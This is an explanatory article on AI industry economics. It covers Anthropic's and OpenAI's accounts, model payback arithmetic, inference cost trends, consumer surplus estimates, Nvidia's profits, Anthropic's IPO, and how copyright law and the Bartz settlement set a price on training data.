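Anthropic's second-quarter profit was its first in the six quarters that the original filing covers, and a temporary discount may have contributed to it. SpaceX charged Anthropic much less than the full price for two months, according to Prof G Media's *How Unprofitable Is AI Really?*. At the full price of $1.25 billion a month, those two months would have cost $2.5 billion, so a 40% discount would account for the entire profit.

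Anthropic attributes the fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to its $5 billion of short-term computing. Paying 12% less for it would have eliminated the quarter's loss. But Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations to charity, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. It estimates that price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

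Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $100 in return for a note that can be exchanged for shares currently worth $100, and the shares then triple in price, the note is worth $300. The company must record a loss of $200 even though it has paid nothing. Anthropic's shares became much more valuable, so it recorded $72.4 billion of such losses. Similar losses on agreements to issue notes made up most of the rest.

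The new shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. But the loss is weak evidence of whether customers pay enough to cover training. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the same half-year. By the end of September the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, of which $94 billion was again an accounting adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

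OpenAI was much further from covering its costs. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $5.7 billion, a gross margin of 39% and an operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the same quarter, excluding donations and pay in shares. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but hardly by enough to explain the gap of $13 billion.

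### Does each model pay for itself?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that a company can lose money even when its models are profitable. On this account, each model earns more than it cost to develop, and the company loses money only because it is already paying for a larger successor.

The arithmetic can work. Suppose every model earns a gross profit of twice its development cost in the year after its release, and each new model costs four times as much as the last:

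| Year | Gross profit from the current model | Cost of developing the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,600 | −800 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 1,600 | +1,600 |

Every model doubles its money, yet the company's losses grow until year 4, when it spends no more on the next model than on the last. With C for the cost of the current model, r for the gross profit it earns per dollar of that cost, and g for the cost of the next model as a multiple of the current one:

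company's result = C × (r − g)

A model pays for itself if r is above 1, and the company makes a profit if r is also above g. Altman and Amodei describe the cases in between, where the model pays for itself but the company doesn't make a profit. The formula leaves out marketing and administration, so real companies need a higher r.

OpenAI's accounts allow a rough estimate of r. If all of its $5.57 billion gross profit in 2025 came from the $7.81 billion of research it paid for in 2024, r was 0.71. The 2024 research had not paid for itself by the end of 2025, though some of it may still be earning money. Anthropic has done better. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its entire computing bill by $7.3 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research computing in all of 2025. Even after subtracting researchers' pay and the marketplaces' share of sales, the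 models from the 2025 research may well have repaid its cost.

### When a model's life is too short

The hypothetical model described earlier costs 100 to train and 1 per unit to serve, and each unit sells for 3. If the developer sells 10 units a month, it earns 20 a month after serving costs and recovers the cost of training in five months. If a better model replaces it after four months, the developer is 20 short. If a rival instead forces the price down to 2 after two months, the developer needs eight months in all.

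Sevilla and colleagues tried this calculation on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so they counted everything it sold in those four months. They estimated revenue at about $6 billion and the cost of inference at about $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

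They then assumed that work on GPT-5 began after the release of its predecessor, o3, in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development over the following four months. At a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, it needed ten months to earn that back but had only four. At a 70% margin, the figure for paying users alone, its gross profit would have been about $4.2 billion, still less than it spent on research and development.

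The audited accounts make the shortfall look larger. Sevilla and colleagues assumed $15 billion in research and development spending for 2025, and the actual figure was $19.18 billion. If the difference fell evenly over the year, research and development over the four months cost about $6.4 billion.

The start date is a weak point in the calculation, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 drew on research for earlier models, and counting that research would raise its cost. Some of the $5 billion also paid for knowledge OpenAI could reuse in GPT-6. If much of the research carries over, four months is too short a period to judge the spending by. Competition still limits how long the results can earn money. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's underlying model within three months.

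### Will inference stay expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers' progress is becoming harder to pay for. Developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Unlike training, longer reasoning adds to the marginal cost of every answer.

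Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. Using a hundred times more computing for inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the improvement from inference would therefore take two successive hundredfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much computing.

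Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities often have high inference costs at first but disputes that those costs stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate.

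Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Costs fall because smaller models come to match older large ones, models reason more concisely, and chips improve. Epoch AI also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 too uncertain to rely on, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and because a better training method more than doubled the gains from reinforcement learning in other experiments.

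Epoch AI's trend has weaknesses too. Small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on standard tests but tend to be less reliable elsewhere, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly than the trend suggests. Ord and Epoch AI are also partly describing different things. The cost of last year's task can fall tenfold while the developer's total inference bill stays as large as before, because customers move on to harder tasks that need more reasoning.

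### What keeps the margin down

Cheaper inference increases a developer's profit per task only if the price falls by less than the cost does. Suppose a task costs 50 to serve and sells for 100, and a year later the cost has fallen to 10. A developer without competitors could keep charging 100 and earn 90 per task. If competition pushes the price down to 20, the gross margin is still 50%, but the developer earns 10 per task instead of 50 and must sell five times as many tasks to repay the same training cost.

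Demand has so far more than made up for lower prices at Anthropic, whose revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter despite the $600 million it gave up through price cuts. Its gross profit is harder to judge because computing costs rose by 80 cents for every additional dollar of revenue that quarter, but some of that increase went to research.

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, because other firms can run these models and sell the answers for little more than the marginal cost. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. According to Sacra, American suppliers such as Fireworks already sold inference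 on an earlier version, Kimi K3. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5.

In the invented example, the developer earns 20 a month for three months and recovers 60 of its training cost. If an open-weight equivalent then forces the price down from 3 to 1.50, the developer earns 5 a month and needs another eight months to recover the remaining 40, unless it can release a better model and charge 3 again.

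The value of a three-month lead depends on the task. The lawyer who had GPT-6.2 Astra check a contract paid about 19 cents. Suppose an open-weight model would do it for 4 cents. Saving 15 cents is trivial if the better model is even slightly less likely to miss a risky clause. But a company that sorts 100 million customer emails a year would save $15 million by switching, if each request were about as long as the lawyer's. Developers can therefore charge a premium for difficult work long after they can no longer charge one for routine work.

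Rivals can also reduce their costs through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. A rival that bought 10 billion output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra at the list price would pay $400,000. That price covers the cost of generating the tokens and perhaps a little of the training, but the rival gets answers that took billions of dollars of research to make possible. Keeping the parameters secret does not prevent this, because the rival's model can learn from the answers.

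Later entrants similarly save money by learning from a leader's research. Economists call it a spillover when one firm pays for knowledge and its competitors use it without sharing the cost.

Suppose a leader pays 100 to train a model, and a rival trains a comparable one for 20 by imitating it. If serving each unit costs 1 and each company sells 50 units, the rival breaks even at a price of 1.40 and the leader at 3. At 1.40, the leader would have to sell 250 units to recover its costs. The rival's advantage is limited because its model arrives later and may be less reliable. If the price stays at 1.40 and the leader stops training new models, the rival will also have nothing newer to copy unless someone else pays for the next advance.

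## Who gains from inference: users, developers, suppliers and investors

When a rival copies a model and undercuts its developer, the developer loses money, but users get similar answers for less. A model can therefore be a bad investment and still make many people better off. Working out who gains requires separating the value a model creates from revenue, profit and market valuation.

At its break-even point, the hypothetical developer sells 50 units at 3, for revenue of 150, and pays all of it to a cloud supplier, 100 for training and 50 for inference. If users would have paid 10 per unit on average, the answers are worth 500 to them, so they have a consumer surplus of 350. If the supplier spends 90 on electricity, buildings and chips, it makes a profit of 60.

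value created = worth to users − cost of resources = 500 − 90 = 410

Value capture is the part of the value created that each party keeps. Users capture 350, the supplier captures 60, and the developer and contributors capture nothing. If the model reduces contributors' sales, the value created is less than 410.

The developer's shares may be worth a great deal even if it makes no profit. A company's market valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and the price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn later. If investors expect the developer to earn 100 a year from its next model, they might value it at 1,000 while its profit is still zero.

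### What users would want for giving AI up

Most users pay nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of what AI is worth to them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate its worth from how much money people would want in return for going without it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys of about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and about 2,000 in March 2026, all AI users. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, which is easier to answer than a question asking them to name a price.

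Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the amount people would want in return for giving up a service already takes account of what they pay for it. Someone who gives up a $20 subscription saves $20. If she would want $50 on top of that, the service is worth $70 to her, and the $50 is her consumer surplus.

Slides by Collis on an estimate for 2024 give the share of users who preferred to keep AI at each amount:

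| Offer for one month | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather keep AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

About half would keep AI at $3, so the median user values it at roughly $3 a month. The mean is the area under the curve, and joining the points with straight lines gives $98. The total for the country is then:

consumer surplus per year = mean monthly value × number of users × 12

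At a mean valuation of $98 a month, 82.3 million users gives an annual total of $97 billion for 2024. In July 2025 the mean was still $98, but there were 98.8 million users, which raised the total to $116 billion. By March 2026 the mean had risen to $124.50 and the number of users to 115.3 million, for a total of $172 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts the July 2026 total at $183 billion. Average valuations fell slightly between March and July, so that increase came from new users.

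These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. About half of the $98 mean comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, which is based on answers at only two prices. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500, and the researchers ignored any value above that, so the true mean may be higher. The median was only about $11, so the half of users below it account for less than 5% of the total surplus.

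Nobody in the surveys had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake. People also tend to want more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. A student might refuse $200 to go without AI for her exam month, yet be unable to pay more than $30 for it. If consumer surplus is what users would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, hers is at most $30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that compensation is the right measure for something people already have, but using it probably makes the total larger.

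The question also covered every AI tool at once. Someone who would have to be paid $100 to give up all chatbots might give up ChatGPT for nothing if Gemini works as well. The researchers found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The estimate therefore measures what users gain from having AI at all, which could be far more than they gain from any one developer's latest model.

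The figures also exclude businesses' gains, although some may be included because nearly half of the users surveyed in March used AI for work. The lawyer who paid 19 cents to have a contract checked might save half an hour, worth $100. If competition forces her to lower her fees, part of the gain goes to her client, who may never have used AI.

Collis calculated that consumers received about 93% of the gains in 2024, by comparing the estimated surplus of $97 billion with roughly $7 billion of American revenue. Developers' gains were smaller than their revenue because they also had costs, which at OpenAI were more than three times revenue that year. Since then, revenue has grown much faster than the estimated surplus. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Revenue is therefore no longer small beside the surplus,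 although much of it came from businesses and from other countries, so the two figures are not shares of one total.

### What cloud suppliers and chip makers receive

OpenAI was in a worse position in 2025 than the developer in the example, according to its leaked accounts. Microsoft alone charged it $17.2 billion, or $1.32 for every dollar of OpenAI's sales. According to Zitron, $10.59 billion of this was for research and development, $6.05 billion for serving customers, and the remaining $0.57 billion for sales, marketing and administration. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million that year.

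OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, so Microsoft had not yet received all of the money. It is also unclear how much of the money was profit, because the accounts record what Microsoft charged but not what it spent to provide the service.

A data centre's owner has to recover the cost of the building and the chips from rent. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. With running costs included, the owner needs $8.5 billion a year in rent to break even over five years, before interest. At $10 billion a year, the owner makes $7.5 billion over the five years, but loses $10.7 billion if the tenant leaves after three years and nobody replaces it.

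Shortages have allowed owners of AI chips to charge more. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly rents had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $15 billion a year, covered one data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s and part of another. If Anthropic got only the first, it would be paying $5.71 per chip-hour, nearly twice the highest rent Denain and Wu used. The actual rate is lower because of the second data centre, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

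Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, publishes its accounts, so its gains are easier to measure. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. That profit was nearly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases.

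Much of a data centre's cost can end up as a chip designer's profit. According to Tully, chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost of building one. That would be about $30 billion of the $38 billion building cost given by Epoch AI. If Nvidia supplied all of that equipment at its usual margin, its gross profit would be $22.7 billion, more than half of the $42.5 billion it costs to build the data centre and operate it over five years. The real share is lower because other firms make some of the equipment. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which Anthropic rents in large numbers.

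Nvidia's position could weaken. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a fall in demand for AI would also hurt it. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, into Nvidia's accounting, and reports that the company's shares fell about 13% after the record results.

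### Do innovators keep only 3%?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their results with a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators kept only around 3% of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Everyone else got the rest, for example through lower prices.

AI developers have so far kept even less than that. OpenAI is losing money, and Anthropic had an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026.

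The estimate fits the industry as a whole much less well. Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year at its latest rate. If that were only 3% of the gains from AI, AI would be creating $8.7 trillion of value a year, around 8% of world economic output. Nobody has measured gains anywhere near that size. The best available figure is $183 billion for American users, and the total would fall well short even if businesses and other countries gained many times as much.

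The comparison is rough, because Nvidia sells chips for many kinds of AI and would earn some profit even without an innovation. It also earns money now from data centres that will serve users for years, while Nordhaus looked at gains over decades. If cheaper chips or a fall in demand reduce Nvidia's margin, the innovators' share could still end up close to 3%.

For now, the profit goes to the company that designs the chips, because its product is the hardest to copy. Rivals need years to design a competitive chip and get it manufactured in large numbers, whereas they can imitate a model within months.

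### Gains on paper and gains in cash

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold, including 147 million extra shares for the banks managing the sale. The extra shares raised the total proceeds to $93.5 billion, from the $81.3 billion first reported. A private sale at the same price brought in another $26 billion.

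Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Critics had called the listing a way for insiders to cash out, but existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion. About 98% of the $119.5 billion total therefore went to Anthropic. The company has $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year, so it will pass much of that money on to cloud and chip suppliers.

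Buyers' returns so far depend on when they bought. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), they rose by 11% to $91.88 on 4 December, so they had closed slightly below $83 the day before. At $91.88, investors who paid $83 had a combined unrealised gain of about $12.8 billion, while anyone who bought at the opening price had an unrealised loss of 18%.

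Even Anthropic's total value is uncertain. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts it at $1.27 trillion at the first day's close, although the share price was higher by then. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that staff and others have a right to but don't yet own.

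A company valued at $1.5 trillion would need steady profits of $75 billion a year to give investors a 5% annual return. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

Staff have gained more on paper than the new investors. Before the listing, employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion shares or similar awards. With S for the share price:

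value of staff holdings = 1.8 billion × (S − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × S

This comes to about $277 billion at the first day's closing price and $261 billion at the 4 December price. About $26 billion of the latter came from trading on 4 December alone. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's holding at more than $40 million. Holdings are very uneven. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each and that each of the seven founders has over $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

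The cash paid out is far smaller than these paper gains. The founders received nearly $2 billion from the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), which matches the value of the shares that existing holders sold. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reports that other employees could sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day of trading, but how much they sold is not public. In an earlier sale at a valuation of $350 billion, staff sold less than the $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Employees who kept their shares did much better, at least on paper, than those who sold then.

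Early investors are in a similar position. Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm, put $435 million into Anthropic, and Cameron values its stake at around $7 billion, about 16 times what it invested. Investors' gains on convertible notes appear as losses in the developers' accounts. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports an accounting charge of $34 billion in Anthropic's results for 2025. OpenAI recorded $41.55 billion of similar losses that year.

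OpenAI's investors can't yet sell their shares on a stock exchange. The company plans to list in 2027, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). It has lowered the valuation it seeks from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

Contributors of training data receive no shares for their work, so they don't gain when a developer's valuation rises. An engineer who joined Anthropic early accepted the risk that her options would be worthless and gained when they became valuable. A novelist took a similar risk when she spent three years on a book, but her return depends on its sales and perhaps a one-off licence fee. A forum writer benefits from a chatbot's free plan, but so does a neighbour who never posted an answer.

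The amounts below cover different periods and, in some cases, different things, so they don't add up to a total:

| Party | What it put in | What it has received so far | How well it is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| American users | Subscription fees, and attention to advertising | Consumer surplus of $183 billion a year, as of July 2026 | Poorly: survey answers about a hypothetical choice |
| Business customers | Most of Anthropic's revenue | Time saved and extra output, some of which goes to their own customers | Hardly at all |
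| OpenAI | $34 billion of costs in 2025 | Revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion | Well: audited accounts, though leaked |
| Anthropic | $18.9 billion of computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 | Revenue of $33.3 billion and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion | Well: published accounts |
| Microsoft, as OpenAI's supplier | Data centres, chips and electricity | $17.2 billion in charges to OpenAI for 2025, not all paid by the end of the year | Charges well, profit not at all |
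| Nvidia | Chip design, and $390 billion in commitments to suppliers | Net profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter | Well, but it includes sales for other kinds of AI |
| Buyers in Anthropic's share sales | $119.5 billion in November 2026 | A paper gain of about $12.8 billion on 4 December | Exactly, but it changes daily |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Their work, often in return for options | About $261 billion on paper before the listing's sales, and nearly $2 billion in cash for the founders | Paper value fairly well, other employees' cash poorly |
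| Contributors | Text, images, code and other work | Usually nothing; $2,500 a book for authors on HarperCollins's terms | Very poorly: no reliable total |

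## What free training data means and what has been paid for data

Training data can be free in at least five senses. A work may be out of copyright, or its author may have licensed it openly. Anyone may be able to read it without charge. The author may have given a platform rights to it by accepting its terms, or a pirate library may offer an unauthorised copy. A developer may pay nothing in any of these cases, but someone still has the right to object in all but the first.

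### Five senses of free

In the United States, books published before 1931 are out of copyright in 2026, so a developer can train on *The Great Gatsby* without asking anyone. A novel published today stays in copyright for the author's lifetime and another 70 years.

An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to reuse a work, usually on conditions. Wikipedia's writers, for example, let anyone reuse their articles if they give credit. It is hard to see how a chatbot could credit everyone whose writing influenced an answer. Developers also can't always tell which data is openly licensed. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets. More than 70% had gaps in their licence information, and the licences listed were wrong over half the time.

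A page without a paywall is free to read, but its writer still owns the copyright. Courts are still working out whether a developer may also copy the page for training.

A platform's terms usually let users keep the copyright in what they post but give the platform broad rights to reuse it and pass it on. Most users accept these terms with a click. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024, according to Jia and colleagues. Platforms can also change their terms after people have posted, though the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has warned that doing so quietly may be deceptive.

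Pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen) offer millions of books without permission from authors or publishers. The copies are free only in that the people who download them don't pay.

| Sense of free | Who has given permission | The novelist's book | The forum writer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of copyright | Nobody has to | No | No |
| Openly licensed | The author, to everyone, often on conditions | No | Only if the forum requires it, as Stack Overflow does |
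| Readable without charge | The author, for reading | No | Yes |
| Granted under a platform's terms | The author, to the platform | No | Yes |
| Copied from a pirate library | Nobody | Quite possibly | Unlikely |

The forum writer chose to post in public and agreed to the forum's terms, but if he posted ten years ago, he almost certainly wasn't thinking about AI training. The novelist agreed only to her publishing contract.

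### How the law sets the starting price

Suppose a developer wants to train on the novel and can buy a printed copy for $20. If the law allows training on any lawfully bought copy, the developer has little reason to pay more than that, and the novelist can't refuse. If the developer needs her permission, she can ask any price, and the developer decides whether the book is worth it.

When nobody knows how a court will rule, the price of permission depends on the odds. With k for the cost of a copy, q for the chance that a court finds training without a licence unlawful, and D for the damages the developer would then pay:

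most a developer would pay for a licence = k + q × D

If damages would be $3,000, a licence is worth $320 to a developer with a 10% chance of losing in court and $1,520 to one with a 50% chance. A developer might pay somewhat more to avoid legal fees or get clean digital files. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, and at that figure a 3.3% chance of losing would justify paying the $5,000 per title that HarperCollins received.

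Under the formula, the forum writer would get almost nothing even if his copyright was infringed. American authors can generally claim these fixed damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time. He never registered his answers, so he would have to prove an actual loss, which would be hard because he gave them away.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Rights holders can opt out, except when research organisations copy the work for scientific research. The data is therefore free unless a rights holder objects in advance, in a form that a crawler can read. A forum's owner can opt out for the whole site, but the people who write answers there have no practical way to opt out for their own posts.

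American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and how the copying affects the market for the work. A use that does something new with the work, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify as fair use.

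### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library out of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this distinction "somewhat nuanced". Anthropic had also bought printed books and scanned them, which Alsup allowed. Under his ruling, a novelist can expect a developer to pay only for one copy of her book.

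In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but his reasoning may not help other developers. Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence that its use of their books had affected the market for those books, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026). In a July 2026 summary of the cases, the law professor Contreras (2026) describes Chhabria's general view as "usually not fair use" and blames the result on "poor lawyering". A trial on other issues in the case was still to come.

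The two judges therefore reached similar results but disagreed about how most future cases should be decided. Other judges don't have to follow either of them. Because Bartz ended in a settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had trained a rival search engine on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross had already shut its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

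The Ross decision may have little bearing on chatbots. Ross's product found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, and it competed directly with the service Ross had copied. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) had already contrasted Ross with developers whose models generate new works that compete only indirectly with the originals. The ruling also binds only the federal trial courts in the Third Circuit's region, which excludes New York and California, where most of the large AI cases are.

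Some writers' advocates also object to the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If a summary of a legal rule has to resemble the rule, protecting the summary comes close to letting a company own the rule.

As of 5 November, American courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The next big decision is likely to come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein has the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the New York Times's. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls the litigation the "most important opportunity" yet to settle the question. The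 defendants have asked Stein to rule for them without a trial, and the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief in October asking him to refuse.

One dispute in that case bears on the price of data. The Copyright Alliance argues that a healthy market in training licences already exists, so a developer that trains without one deprives the owner of a fee. Both judges in the 2025 cases refused to count such lost fees, because the owner loses a fee only if the law already requires a licence. Traverse Legal's *AI Copyright Litigation* lists the weight of this market among the main open questions. If Stein accepts the argument, the licences developers have already signed become evidence that they needed them, which gives developers a reason to sign fewer in future.

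European courts have reached different results, partly because the facts differed. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes image models. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in Britain. The judge ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

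On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this. OpenAI could still appeal. Under the court's reasoning, a licence is worth more for works that models tend to memorise, such as famous songs, than for works such as little-read novels.

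### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books, and the company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

The money compensates rights holders for piracy, and Anthropic can't treat it as payment for a licence. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), rights holders gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept the right to sue over the output of Anthropic's models and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

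To qualify, a book had to be in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic downloaded, and somebody had to have registered it with the Copyright Office in time. That left 482,460 works out of the millions of files Anthropic had copied. By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, a very high rate for a class action. The breakdown below follows a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, which appears in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026):

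| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration and other costs | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed work, before deductions | $3,405 |
| Per claimed work, after deductions | $3,127 |
| Author's half | $1,564 |

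Press reports usually put the payment at about $3,000 a title, which is the whole fund divided by all the listed works. The payment after fees is slightly higher because nobody claimed 42,000 of those works and because Judge Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, nearly seven times the estimated value of their time, and she allowed 3.75 times that value, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín approves historic Bartz v. Anthropic Class Action settlement* (2026).

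The $3,000 Anthropic paid per work is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 and a fiftieth of the $150,000 maximum. For all the listed works, it would have owed $362 million at the minimum and $72 billion at the maximum, which it could not have paid. It paid $1.5 billion, about what it spent on computing in two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

Authors and publishers generally split each payment equally if the publishing contract is still in force and both have filed a claim. For textbooks and other educational works, the split depends on the contract. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half could be about $21 million.

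Many authors resent sharing the money. One complained online that her first publisher had failed to register three of her books with the Copyright Office, so they earned her nothing, and would still take half the payment for the two it did register. Anthropic may have treated all five books the same way, but only the two registered ones qualified for $3,127 each.

The lead plaintiffs also have mixed feelings. Charles Graeber told NPR he was proud the authors had held together against Anthropic, but that after two years of travel and lost work, "I'm much poorer for this settlement". Andrea Bartz, for whom the case is named, said developers were using books to train models that would put authors out of a job. A reader of Writer Beware said a relative who writes scholarly books was happy both to have Claude use them and to receive some money for the piracy.

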